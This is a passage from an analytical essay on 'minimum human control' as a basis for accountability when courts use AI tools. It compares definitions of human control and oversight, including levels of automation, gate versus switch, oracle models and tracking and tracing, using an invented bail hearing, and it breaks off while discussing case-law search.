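# Minimum human control as a basis for accountability in AI-assisted justice

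## AI tools in courts and the proposal for a minimum of human control

Courts, prosecutors and prison services use artificial intelligence (AI) to transcribe hearings, search case law, draft documents and estimate how likely a person is to reoffend. In most of these uses, a person still makes the formal decision, as when a judge signs a judgment or a parole board votes. The decision is AI-assisted if software contributed to it, for example by producing a text, ranking, score or recommendation. Minimum human control is a proposal for keeping someone answerable for such decisions. For each task that a court gives to an AI tool, an identifiable person or office would have to hold at least a certain degree of control, called the control threshold, so that anyone harmed by the outcome could trace it to someone who has to explain it.

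Most parts of this proposal are scattered across official texts on AI in courts, and the word "control" has several meanings in those texts.

### The tools and the people around them

D'Andrea (2026), in *Judiciary, Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, traces the growing interest in AI tools in courts to old complaints that rulings are unpredictable and too many cases are waiting.

Transcription is the simplest task. Software turns the recording of a hearing into text, and anyone who doubts a line can check it against the recording. Legal search is older than its recent publicity suggests. Lupo (2022), in *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the first experiments with AI and law to the 1980s and mentions HYPO, a system that modelled arguments in American trade-secrets cases. Newer search tools accept questions in ordinary language. Their errors are harder to notice than transcription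 errors, because a judge who reads the cases a tool has found cannot tell from them whether it missed others.

Drafting is the newest of the main tasks and depends on generative AI, which produces new text on request. Lopes (2025) reports that some judges have started to use generative AI for parts of their decision-making. *Artificial Intelligence in Victoria’s Courts and Tribunals*, an Australian consultation paper by the Victorian Law Reform Commission, lists fast analysis and summary of complex information among the benefits, and invented cases and precedents among the risks. Carnat argues that generative systems are harder to oversee than earlier automated systems, which processed data according to preset rules. Generative systems can perform many different tasks, and they work with more autonomy and even less scrutiny of the data behind them.

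Risk scoring has the most direct bearing on a person's liberty. American courts have long used scoring tools in decisions from pretrial release to sentencing, probation and parole, though Lopes notes that only some of these tools use AI. The best known is COMPAS, which is made by a private company. According to the expert study annexed to CEPEJ's *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2018), COMPAS draws on 137 questions that the defendant answers or staff fill in from criminal records, including whether the defendant has a telephone at home and has trouble paying bills. It produces a score from 1 to 10, which the judge weighs with everything else. When the company refused to share its algorithm, the investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained data from public authorities and hired its own scientist. It reported that the tool had more often given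 high-risk ratings to black people who then did not reoffend, but the company disputed this reading.

CEPEJ, the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice, is a body of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. In an appendix to the charter, it sorted uses of AI by how far courts should welcome them. It encourages better case-law search and chatbots that help people find legal information. Tools that help draw up compensation scales require "considerable methodological precautions". Attempts to predict court decisions should wait for more research, and CEPEJ had "the most extreme reservations" about profiling individuals in criminal cases. The ranking goes by task, as the proposed minimum would, but it grades the risk of each use without specifying how much a person must do to control it.

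CEPEJ was also writing before most judges had used such tools. Its experts found in 2018 that judges in Council of Europe countries did not seem to be using predictive software day to day, although the appeal courts of Douai and Rennes in France had tried one product for three months in 2017. By contrast, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) was already introducing AI tools when it adopted its *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Charter* (2026) in January, including some to assist its two courts in their judicial work.

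Several people and institutions shape an AI tool's output before a judge uses it. A ministry of justice may have commissioned and paid for the tool. A vendor built it, chose the data and decided what the screen shows. The court's administration installed it, set the defaults and may have trained the staff. A clerk may have typed the query and pasted the answer into a draft. In EU law, the vendor is normally the provider, which develops a tool and puts it on the market or into service, and the body that uses the tool under its own authority is the deployer. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Administration of Justice* (2026) makes a similar distinction between judicial administrations, which implement AI systems and have governance duties of their own, and judges, who use them. The distinction matters because the ordinary means of holding judges to account do not apply to everyone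 involved. The Justice Speakers Institute, an American judicial education organisation, points out that developers and vendors are not subject to the canons of judicial conduct or to judicial discipline.

### What it means to answer for a decision

Writers in this debate often use accountability, responsibility and liability interchangeably. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Responsibility means that an outcome is properly attributed to a person or office, for praise, blame or repair. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or undergo punishment, and it can exist without fault. A state that compensates a man for months of wrongful detention is liable even if every official acted reasonably. A court president who has to tell a parliamentary committee why a transcription system lost a week of hearings is accountable,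 but may still not be responsible for the loss.

A responsibility gap is a harmful outcome for which no one can fairly be held responsible. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, give an example from war, in which an autonomous weapon attacks a target that no soldier could lawfully have attacked. Those who might be responsible include the commander, those who oversaw the operation, the manufacturer, the programmers and whoever reviewed the weapon before its use. Each can argue that they played only a small part in the decision, that the machine was complex and that nobody predicted how it would behave on the battlefield. Criminal liability requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and it may be that none of them had any of these. Amoroso and Tamburrini see the same problem in court, where a wrongful AI-based decision may lead to disciplinary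 or compensation proceedings and it is unclear whom to blame.

How far AI disturbs judicial accountability depends on how judges answer for their decisions without it, which they do in three main ways. First, they give reasons. The Council of Europe explains in its guidance on human rights and AI that the reasoning of a detention order helps to settle whether the detention was arbitrary under the European Convention on Human Rights. Second, their decisions are open to appeal, and a higher court can replace a wrong judgment without finding the judge blameworthy. Third, judges can be disciplined for misconduct. In most legal systems, an honest mistake of law is not misconduct, and a losing party cannot sue the judge over one.

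AI strains appeal, reasons and discipline to different degrees. Appeal still works fairly well, since the higher court examines the judgment regardless of who or what wrote the first draft. Reasons are more vulnerable, because if a tool drafted them and the judge approved them, they may justify the decision adequately but poorly record why the judge made it. A responsibility gap would show most clearly in discipline, which depends on fault. A judge who relied in good faith on a tool that the ministry had approved has a decent defence, and the disciplinary body has no power over anyone else involved.

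### From "user control" to a minimum

The idea of a minimum goes back to the fifth principle of the CEPEJ charter, "under user control", which calls for users to be "informed actors and in control of their choices". AI tools should increase users' autonomy. Justice professionals should be able to review the judicial decisions and data behind a result at any moment, and should not necessarily be bound by that result, given the particular features of the case. Users must be told in clear language whether a proposed solution is binding, what other options exist, and that they have a right to legal advice and to a court. They must also be told if AI has already processed their case, and they may object and have a court hear it directly. CEPEJ also wants computer literacy programmes for users, and debates that involve legal professionals.

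"User" here refers both to the judge or other professional who reviews the data and can depart from the result, and to the litigant who has a right to legal advice and a hearing before a court. The shift between the two is easier to see in a note presenting the charter, where CEPEJ (2018) described what "the judge" should be able to do and then what "each user" should be told. Control for a judge means the power to go back to the sources and decide otherwise. Litigants get information and a way out of the automated process, but no control over how the tool works or how the judge reads its output. The argument about accountability concerns the judge's kind of control, so from here on "user" means the person who works with the output, usually a judge or official.

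Even for judges, the principle sets no minimum level of control. CEPEJ asks that professionals be *able* to review the data. A judge who has that ability and never uses it complies just as fully as one who checks every source, and the principle does not specify how much checking a given task deserves. Under the charter's first principle, CEPEJ also prefers tools with ethical rules built into the design. According to a footnote, the program's designers then make the ethical choice "upstream", so that it is not left to the user. That may well be wise, but it deliberately gives the vendor some of the control, and a rule that covers only the judge would miss that part.

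The charter leaves developers and courts to assess their own compliance. It ends with a form on which they tick a box for each principle, on a scale from fully integrated to not integrated, and add up the columns. Only one line of the form covers user control. CEPEJ describes the exercise as purely informative and no substitute for certification, which it addressed in a later study.

The five principles do not cover who is responsible when a tool fails. Lupo's 2022 article reports this gap after comparing the charter with other ethical documents on AI. Lupo collected 108 documents, partly from an inventory kept by the organisation AlgorithmWatch. A junior researcher coded each sentence by the principles it mentioned, and a senior researcher checked and corrected the coding. They identified 70 principles. Transparency was the most common, appearing in 83.3% of the documents, and non-discrimination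 appeared in 79.6%. The need to determine responsibility for failures appeared in 53.7%, but not in the charter, which was the only document in the sample devoted to AI in justice.

Accountability appeared more often. Lupo found it in 66.7% of the documents and counted three references to it in the charter. The two results are compatible because Lupo used the "accountability" code for mechanisms that audit a system and control it from outside. A court can have its software audited every year and still not know who is responsible when the software misleads a judge.

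These percentages count any document that mentions a subject, even in a single sentence. The sample leans towards Europe and North America and contains only documents in English, French, Spanish and German. All but six of the 108 documents were non-binding. The 53.7% is evidence that responsibility for failure was a common concern among drafters by the early 2020s, which makes its absence from the charter noticeable, but it does not show that the other documents had solved the problem.

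Lupo also coded only the principles and left out the annexed expert study, which does discuss the judge's own exposure in one paragraph. The experts write that a judge who decides against an algorithm's prediction takes a risk by assuming greater responsibility. The judge may be reluctant to do so, especially if they have to stand for election or face disciplinary, civil or even criminal liability. This complicates the hope that control and responsibility will support each other, because a judge who exercises control by departing from the tool feels more exposed than one who follows it.

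The proposal for a minimum of human control should not be attributed to Lupo, whose 2022 article recommends other remedies, including training, stakeholder involvement in development, an advisory board and eventually binding law. Lupo's 2019 article, *Regulating (Artificial) Intelligence in Justice*, reviews AI tools for lawyers and court administrations and a selection of the frameworks meant to govern them. Its abstract points out the lack of comprehensive and binding rules but does not propose a minimum of human control.

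Amoroso and Tamburrini come closer to the proposal. They borrow the idea of "meaningful human control" from the diplomatic debate on autonomous weapons and argue that AI in judicial proceedings needs it too. In the weapons case, they want human control to ensure compliance with the law, prevent responsibility gaps, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's rights. They also hold that the control required varies with the circumstances of each use, and they adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey to describe the options. Their account already contains most of the proposal, since the required level of control depends on the task and exists partly so that someone can be held accountable.

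Courts and lawyers' bodies have since supplied much of what the CEPEJ charter left out. The American Bar Association (ABA), in *Resolution 604*, calls for human authority, oversight and control over AI and considers it inappropriate to shift legal responsibility to an algorithm. The CJEU is more specific and requires responsibility for every AI-assisted document to be clearly assigned internally, to avoid what its charter calls "accountability gaps". Accountability for the final product rests with the individual, and judges and advocates general (the court members who deliver independent opinions on cases) are to remain "in full control" of judicial procedures. That standard may be too demanding for a judge who has not read every line of a machine translation. A minimum threshold of human control is in effect an attempt to replace it with one that a court can verify.

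### The argument and its two readings

Put together, the steps that these texts take separately form an argument:

1. Someone must answer for every judicial decision.
2. An AI tool cannot answer for one.
3. A person can fairly answer only for what they sufficiently controlled.
4. Courts can define sufficient control in advance and check whether it is present.

Therefore, courts may use AI only where that control exists.

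The first premise is nearly uncontroversial if "answer" means giving reasons and accepting review. If it means that someone must be to blame whenever a decision turns out badly, the premise is false, because courts have never worked that way. Appeal courts routinely reverse judgments that nobody was at fault for giving. A defender of the proposal should therefore rely on the weaker meaning, and should not promise litigants that someone will be to blame for every bad decision.

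The supporters have a good case for the second premise. A group of American judges and a professor wrote in guidelines for courts that "judicial authority is vested solely in judicial officers, not in AI systems," according to LawNext's *ABA Working Group Publishes Guidelines for Responsible AI Use* (2025). Amoroso and Tamburrini give a more philosophical argument. A machine can have operational autonomy, which is the capacity to carry out a task without human intervention, and even a thermostat has a little of it. Personal autonomy belongs to self-aware beings who act on their own intentions, and Amoroso and Tamburrini see no basis at present for ascribing it to machines. Accountability also requires someone who can face consequences, such as losing office, and a language model cannot, even though it can now produce a fluent explanation of a ruling.

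Most of the disagreement is over the third premise. It is plausible for blame, because it seems unfair to discipline a clerk for an error the clerk could not have detected, but much less plausible for liability, since the law often makes people and institutions pay for things they did not control. The premise also does not specify whose control counts. A judge may have had little control over a risk score, while the ministry had considerable control because it chose the tool and could have refused it. If the ministry's control is sufficient, the argument permits uses in which the judge has hardly any, which its supporters probably do not want.

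The fourth premise is partly empirical. Court bodies already treat human control as something to plan for, which supports the premise. The American National Center for State Courts advises courts to have written policies that define acceptable uses of AI and how to respond when things go wrong, and it treats the required level of human oversight as variable. One doubt is that generative tools move easily from one task to another, so a threshold set for summarising may no longer fit when a judge asks the same tool to suggest a sentence. A second doubt comes from human rights law. The European Court of Human Rights has held that no single unvarying rule can define a fair trial, because fairness depends on the circumstances and on the proceedings as a whole. Human control may be just as hard to define by a fixed standard.

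The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that answerability outweighs whatever a court would gain by using a tool without sufficient control. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe this as a tension between ethics based on consequences and ethics based on duties. Someone who looks to consequences may favour a tool that avoids typically human biases, even if it reduces human control, while someone who starts from duties may insist that a person remain involved in the decision regardless. The second view has great force for a prison sentence but less for a rough transcript of a scheduling hearing, which is one reason to set the threshold task by task.

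The proposal is ambiguous about the purpose of the threshold. It could be a condition for using a tool, which would apply before any case arises and bind the deployer. If judges in a given court cannot exercise the required control over a task, the court may not give that task to the tool. Or the threshold could be a rule for deciding who is responsible, which would apply afterwards, when an appeal court, a disciplinary body or an inquiry asks whether a judge had enough control over an outcome to answer for it. The CEPEJ principle is closer to the first, because it describes what professionals must be able to do. The CJEU's rule on attribution concerns responsibility but does not use a threshold. Under that rule the individual answers for the final product, and full control is a separate duty.

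The two readings can give different answers in the same case. Suppose a court approves a drafting tool on the condition that judges have an hour to check each draft against the file. They have that hour for months, until two colleagues fall ill and the caseload doubles. A judge with ten minutes to spare then signs a judgment that cites a nonexistent case. If the threshold is a condition of use, it was met when the court approved the tool, and the fault lies with whoever kept the tool running after judges no longer had the hour. If the threshold is a rule of responsibility, it may excuse the judge, who did not have sufficient control. But judges who know that less control means less blame have a reason not to look too closely. And if the court's administration can show that it followed the approved procedure, the litigant wins the appeal but nobody is responsible for the error.

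## What it means for a person to control an AI-assisted decision

The main definitions of human control in the literature use different criteria, so a judge who is in control of a decision by one definition may not be by another. This makes a minimum of human control hard to treat as a point on a single scale, even though some cases are easy to rank. For example, a judge with an hour to check a draft has more control over it than a judge with ten minutes.

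An invented bail hearing makes them easier to compare. A judge must decide whether a man charged with burglary goes home until his trial or waits in jail. A risk tool has scored him 7 out of 10, and the court's administration has set the tool to recommend detention at 7 or above. He would have scored 5 if he hadn't missed a court date last year. He was in hospital that day, but the tool records only that he did not appear. His lawyer has a letter from the hospital. The hearing takes eight minutes, and the judge signs the detention order, without which nobody can hold the man.

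### Levels of automation

Engineers have often treated control as a scale. The best-known version, which Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues published in 2000, has ten levels, and *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) lists them all. At level 1 the person does everything. At the next levels, the computer offers a full set of options (level 2), narrows them to a few (3), suggests one (4), carries out its suggestion if the person approves (5), or gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts (6). From level 7 it acts without waiting for the person, and the levels differ in whether it informs anyone afterward. At level 10 it ignores the person.

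An assessment catalogue, *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), reduces the scale of human involvement to four levels: human control, human in the loop, human on the loop and human out of the loop. Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale for judicial AI is similar but has five levels.

The bail hearing looks like level 4, since the tool suggests detention and the judge decides. However, Parasuraman and colleagues rated each stage of a task separately, from gathering and analysing information to choosing and acting. A single rating for the whole hearing would hide the fact that the judge makes the final choice but has no part in the analysis, where the tool turns a missed court date into two extra points.

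### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the ladder also hides a break between levels 5 and 6. They keep the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop", which disciplines use in conflicting ways, but define them by cause and effect. A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces a decision by default, but the person can step in to prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

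Approval and veto differ in what happens when the judge does nothing. If the judge falls ill before responding, the man's detention order takes effect if the judge has only a veto, but not if the court requires approval. Extending the time for a veto from a minute to a week would make the judge's work easier, but the order would still take effect if the judge did not respond. This is why Baum and Laux see a difference in kind between approval and veto, although the two are next to each other on the ladder.

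The difference also affects what an inquiry can find out later. A signature proves that someone acted, but an unused veto leaves open whether the judge studied the case and agreed with the tool or never looked at it. Baum and Laux do not dismiss the watchful judge who lets a sound order pass. That judge made no causal difference to the order but would have stopped a bad one, and much of good oversight consists of this.

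A judge is a gate if no order can be made without the judge's signature, but the judge's thinking may still have no influence on what the order says. A judge who signs every recommendation within seconds is as much a gate as one who reads every file. Baum and Laux therefore reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a process and intervene in it in order to substantially reduce the risks that the AI creates. They treat this role as always corrective, and they interpret the human oversight required by the EU's AI Act in the same way. A bail judge who has to sign the order and also watch for faults in the tool has two jobs, and routine signing may make it harder to keep the distance that monitoring requires. Baum and Laux suggest adding an independent overseer at another level, such as a court official who checks each month whether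 missed court dates are inflating scores.

The definitions apply to a process, so whether the judge counts as a gate or a switch depends on where one draws the boundaries of that process. The judge is a gate for the detention order but neither a gate nor a switch for the score, because the tool produces the score beforehand and the judge cannot change it. Some processes have to be split before the definitions fit. If a court automatically released everyone with a score of 3 or less and sent the rest to a judge, the judge would be a gate for some cases and have no role in the others.

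Baum and Laux also distinguish corrective control by when it happens. It is synchronous if the person can intervene before a decision takes effect, and asynchronous if the person reviews past decisions and adjusts the process for future ones. In the anticipatory mode, the person sets limits on the system's actions before it runs. The court administration that chose 7 as the cut-off may have this kind of control over the bail tool, but only if it inspects the results and can revise the number. Baum and Laux classify a choice that nobody can revisit as design.

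Baum and Laux treat how the person thinks as a separate question. In a complementary arrangement, the person could have formed the same judgment without the system. In a hybrid one, the judgment depends on the system's way of representing the case, as when a surgeon operates with computer images laid over the patient's body. Their example of the complementary kind is a judge with a recidivism score, which seems a little generous. They also describe a hospital doctor whose sense of danger has, after long use, come to depend on an early-warning system. A judge who has read a score before every hearing for ten years could well be in the same position.

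### A person as an oracle

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) takes its definitions from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a machine can solve by following fixed rules. The standard model of a computer in this field is a simple device that reads and writes symbols on a tape. An oracle machine has a second tape, on which it sometimes writes a question. An outside source, the oracle, instantly replaces the question with an answer, and the machine then continues by its own rules. Mathematicians use this model to study what a machine could do if it had help with a problem, without needing to know how the oracle finds its answers.

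Chiodo and colleagues put a person in the oracle's place. The developer writes the machine, T, which determines when to query the person and what to do with each answer. The person's answers form a function, f. Together, T and f make up the system Tᶠ, which produces the decision. Chiodo and colleagues assume only that the developer cannot know the answers in advance and has to build a machine that can use whatever the person says. They do not assume that the person is correct or consistent.

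The definitions depend on whether a person's answer can affect the outcome. A question is a "real query" if at least two of the person's possible answers would leave the machine with different sets of possible outputs. The person may also be able to stop the machine, but stopping does not count as an output.

Chiodo and colleagues call an arrangement trivial monitoring if the machine makes no real queries to the person. The person can halt the process but not steer it, and the machine computes a total function, which has an output for every input regardless of the person. In an endpoint action, the machine makes exactly one real query and then stops, with the person's answer as its output (a many-one reduction). In an involved interaction, it makes more than one query, possibly without any fixed limit, and continues computing between them (a Turing reduction). In their example, a route planner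 can show a driver one route to accept or reject, or several to choose from. It can also start from the driver's wish to visit a sibling, ask a series of questions, and end up recommending the train.

The bail hearing is an endpoint action because the judge's choice between release and detention is the output, provided that refusing to detain the man sets him free. If a refusal only sent the case back to the queue while he stayed in his cell, the machine could produce only one order and the judge could only stop it, so the arrangement would be trivial monitoring. Baum and Laux would still call the judge a gate, since no order could be issued without the judge's signature.

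The test for a real query has an odd consequence in yes-or-no decisions. If the tool asks the judge five questions about the man's home and work, and both release and detention remain possible until the last answer, only the last question is a real query, even if the earlier answers determine how the last one counts. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge with an arithmetical example that whether a query is real depends on the whole computation. They also note that a fixed series of questions is mathematically close to a single choice from a long menu. Twenty yes-or-no questions correspond to a menu of 1,048,576 options, which no person could use. The two arrangements would therefore give a judge very different amounts of practical control, even though they are nearly equivalent mathematically.

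The model runs into a more serious difficulty when Chiodo and colleagues apply it to SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. Banks relied so heavily on its scores that the CJEU held in 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision. Chiodo and colleagues say that the bank had "slipped back" from endpoint action to trivial monitoring, because a machine could accept everyone above a cut-off and reject everyone below it without a person. A judge who always detained at 7 would have slipped back in the same way. But in their model, the type of arrangement depends on how the machine can use a person's answers, not on what those answers are. The judge's habits belong to f, and T stays the same. Chiodo and colleagues have therefore used a category meant for design to classify conduct. A court that wants to know whether its judges control a tool has to examine both the tool's design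 and the judges' conduct, but it can certify only the design before the first case.

### Whether deeper involvement makes responsibility harder to attribute

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction. Each question from the machine shows the person something about what it is doing and gives them a chance to correct it, which makes the process easier to explain. But they argue that more exchanges between person and machine unavoidably make it harder to establish whose contribution led to the result. If the person makes a single choice at the end, that choice is easy to identify. Over forty exchanges, however, each answer changes what the machine asks next, and each question changes how the person sees the case. A full log would record who contributed what, but it might not show which contributions mattered.

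The argument is conceptual and untested by experiment. It is convincing for some tools but much less so for others. Suppose the bail tool asked the judge the same five yes-or-no questions in every case, including whether the man had missed court deliberately, and then calculated a recommendation. An auditor could rerun the calculation with one answer changed, or try all 32 combinations. If the answer about the missed date turned release into detention, the auditor could see that in the log. The judge would have contributed more than in the original hearing, and the effect of that contribution would be just as clear.

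An open conversation with a generative tool is different because the tool might have asked other questions if the judge had changed the third answer, and nobody knows how the judge would have replied. The claim by Chiodo and colleagues holds up well here. They could fairly object that five fixed questions are not a full involved interaction by their definition. But in that case the difficulty comes from the open-ended form of the exchange, and a court could avoid much of it by using structured questions.

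The claim also assumes that attribution is easier in simple arrangements, which is true only in a limited sense. Chiodo and colleagues describe a March 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car with a human driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian. They class the arrangement as trivial monitoring. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the collision but kept misclassifying her, and it warned the driver, who had been looking down, only 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver was held criminally liable, but the company was not, despite its poor safety culture. The driver was easy to identify, but that did not settle how much of the fault was hers. A signature on a bail order can likewise identify the person who made the final decision without settling how much of the fault is theirs.

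The two versions of the paper also differ on explainability. In the May 2025 version, Chiodo and colleagues wrote that deeper human involvement makes a process less predictable, and that predictability is the same as explainability. If so, deeper involvement would make both explanation and attribution harder, and there would be no trade-off between them. They left that passage out of the September revision. The revised position is more plausible, since a process can be easy to follow afterwards even if nobody could have predicted it.

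Courts sometimes assign liability even when the cause of a harm is uncertain. Chiodo and colleagues themselves cite British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Workers had inhaled fibres at several employers, and doctors could not establish which employer's fibres had made them ill. The courts held employers liable for materially increasing the risk, and at one stage apportioned liability by length of exposure. A similar approach might work for compensation when a decision follows a long exchange between a judge and an AI tool. It would be harder to justify in disciplinary proceedings, where a judge's own fault matters.

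### Tracking and tracing

The definitions so far concern where a person stands in a process and how often they contribute. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that neither is enough, because a person may be in the loop and only press a button when a light comes on. The paper starts from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if the way they decided on it was sensitive to reasons and was their own. A phobia undermines the first condition, and brainwashing undermines the second. The paper extends both conditions from a single mind to a system of people and machines.

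Their tracking condition requires the system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. A system meets this condition only if it would behave differently if those reasons were different. They illustrate it with software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. The software did well, but someone noticed that it was relying on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

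The bail tool has a comparable fault. It would have given the man a 7 whether he had been in hospital or on the run, although the difference matters a great deal to flight risk. But the condition applies to the whole system, which here includes the judge and the lawyers. The hearing tracks a reason that the tool misses if the lawyer produces the hospital letter and the judge would release the man because of it, but not if the judge follows the score regardless. The court could also improve tracking without asking more of the judge, by not using the tool in cases it handles badly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars if they cannot cope with cyclists.

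The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's business, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Together they meet both requirements, but no one person does, so there is a responsibility gap.

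The same thing could easily happen at the bail hearing. An engineer at the vendor knows that the tool ignores the reasons for a missed court date, but thinks that detention is a matter for judges. The judge knows that the man may rightly hold the court to account, but assumes that the tool does not count court dates missed because of a hospital stay. Training could teach the judge what the engineer knows about the tool. Tracing can also link responsibility to an earlier decision, as when a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that pilots and other users should check beforehand whether a system will let them do their duty, and that designers must make this check feasible. The judge would then need to find out what goes into the score before the first hearing, since eight minutes in court are too short to do so.

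Neither condition requires the person in control to be the judge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow the relevant reasons to come from designers, lawmakers or others in the chain. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, build on this by distinguishing proximal reasons, which concern a single action, from distal ones, such as long-term plans and values. A judge may respond well to the facts of each case while the court gradually abandons its commitment to detain people before trial only when necessary. Rules set in advance can protect such commitments. Baum and colleagues argue that whoever sets these rules for an AI agent must answer for what it does, even when not at fault, because that person had the opportunity to take precautions.

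The two conditions are hard to apply. *Meaningful human control* (2021) noted that nobody had yet described the general properties a system needs to satisfy them. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) asks whether a person needs expert knowledge of a system's inner logic or only needs to know how it usually behaves. He also points out that reasons do not always favour one option. The hospital letter may remove one worry about the man on bail, but a new job and an unstable address could still leave both release and detention defensible. Tracking then rules out the bad decisions but does not determine which of the remaining ones to take, and a tool that always makes a recommendation can hide the fact that someone still has to choose.

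Whether the conditions can be met to different degrees also matters for a minimum of control. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), it is unclear whether Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven meant their account to be all or nothing. They write that tracking may need a reasonable threshold of reliability and that the required responsiveness varies with the context, so tracking seems to come in degrees. Tracing looks more like a yes-or-no condition because it requires at least one suitable person, although that person's understanding can be better or worse.

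### Three versions of the hearing

If these definitions all measured the same thing, they would rank courtrooms in the same order. The table compares three versions of the bail hearing. In the careful signature, the judge reads the file, hears the lawyer and then decides. In the empty signature, the judge signs whatever the tool recommends. In the careful veto, a detention order takes effect after an hour unless the judge cancels it, and the judge spends that hour reading the file. Few legal systems would let a court detain people by default, but the case is useful for comparison.

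| | Careful signature | Empty signature | Careful veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of automation | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Baum and Laux | Gate | Gate, but no oversight | Switch, with oversight if the judge is prepared for it |
| Chiodo and colleagues | Endpoint action | Endpoint action by design, trivial monitoring in conduct | Endpoint action |
| Tracking | Yes, if the hospital letter counts | No | Yes, if the hospital letter counts |
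| Tracing to the judge | Yes, if the judge knows what the score leaves out | No, if the judge knows nothing about the score | Yes, if the judge knows what the score leaves out |

The ladder ranks the empty signature above the careful veto, while tracking and tracing rank it below. The model by Chiodo and colleagues classifies both as the same design because it does not separate a gate from a switch, that is, input the machine asks for from input it does not. A rule that required only a human signature would allow the empty signature and rule out the careful veto, even though the man with the hospital letter would have a better chance of going home under the veto.

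A court therefore has to specify which kind of control it wants before it can set a minimum. Requiring a gate guarantees that someone signs every order, but a judge who signs blindly may understand nothing about the score. The requirement thus does little to satisfy the premise that people can fairly answer only for what they sufficiently controlled. Tracing fits that premise better, but it is harder to verify, and the person it identifies may work for the vendor or the court administration, where judicial discipline doesn't apply.

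The public may not draw these distinctions either. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two online experiments with 780 participants, who read about a hospital's AI tool that wrongly gave a patient low priority, after which the patient died. They rated the responsibility of the tool, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it. Ratings for the nurse, the IT staff and the board were very similar whether the nurse was in the loop or on it, and changed markedly only when the nurse was out of it. In the second experiment, a failure of tracking and tracing shifted blame towards the IT staff and the board, but explained only about 2 to 3% of the variation in their ratings and made no significant difference to the nurse's rating. If people think about courts in the same way, a judge who signs a detention order based on an AI tool's output will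 get about as much blame whether or not anyone understood the tool.

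## Whether a judge can check what the tool produced

A judge can catch a tool's mistakes without understanding how the tool works, provided there is something to compare its output with. In *AI Accountability in Judicial Proceedings*, Contini, Ontanu and Velicogna (2024) accept that a court may use a tool nobody can explain if the judge can compare its output with its input. If the judge cannot do this, they see a threat to judicial independence and to a fair trial, whether the tool uses AI or an old-fashioned statistical formula.

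Contini (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of Humans, Law and Technology Interactions*, suggested that a tool may still be acceptable when nobody can compare its output with its input, provided someone can inspect the procedure that turns one into the other. These two checks look like a promising basis for minimum human control, because a court can apply them to one task at a time without first defining control.

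### The work moves and the accountability stays

Contini and colleagues borrow from actor–network theory, a school of sociology that treats people, rules and machines as parts of one network and studies how each affects the others. On this view, a court that installs software hands over some of its work to a system that also influences how people work. A case-management system, for example, sends summonses and shows the clerk which steps are possible next.

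When older software took over a task, accountability for the task moved with it. If a case-management system sends a summons to the wrong address, an engineer can inspect the code and determine whether the design, a technical fault or a clerk caused the error, and the ministry that owns the system has to explain it. Contini and colleagues find that when the tool is opaque AI, it takes over the work but the judge remains accountable for the outcome. Contini had earlier described the same change as a "silent" transfer of accountability from developers to users.

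This finding describes who has to answer in practice, without defending the arrangement. In the 2020 article, Contini wrote that judges are accountable for decisions they make with a risk score, but also that they cannot be accountable for using one because they have no effective oversight of it. These statements are consistent only if the first describes the law and the second describes what would be fair. The evidence is also limited. Contini and colleagues analysed documents and earlier research, collected no new data, and found so few AI tools in European courts that they relied mainly on an American example for predictive tools.

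### Minutes on a second screen

Many Italian judges dictate the minutes of civil hearings to speech recognition software. The words appear on the judge's screen and often on a second screen for the lawyers and parties, who can object to a line while everyone still remembers what the witness said. The judge corrects the text and signs it. None of them needs to know how the software turns sound into words to check the minutes.

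The check takes little extra effort because it happens during the hearing, by people who are already there. They also have opposing interests, so an error that one side would let pass is likely to bother the other. If the software transcribes a word wrongly and the judge leaves the error in, Contini considers the judge accountable by default, since it would be hard to prove that the developer was at fault for one wrong expression. That seems fair, because the judge could easily have corrected it.

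Contini and colleagues write that this cross-check reduces the risk of a later dispute over the minutes to zero, which is too strong. A lawyer who is watching a witness can miss a dropped "not", and a party who reads the language poorly gets little help from the second screen. The time needed to check the same software's output also varies with the kind of record a court keeps. Short minutes are quick to check, but checking a verbatim transcript of a six-hour hearing against the recording would take at least another six hours.

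### Two ways of searching past judgments

A search tool is harder to check, because its input is every judgment in the database. Sentenze Web, the database of Italy's Court of Cassation, keeps this problem manageable with a simple search. The court's documentation centre labels each judgment by fixed criteria, such as whether it is civil or criminal, the type of decision, the chamber and the year. A judge can filter by these labels or search for a keyword, a decision number or a statute.

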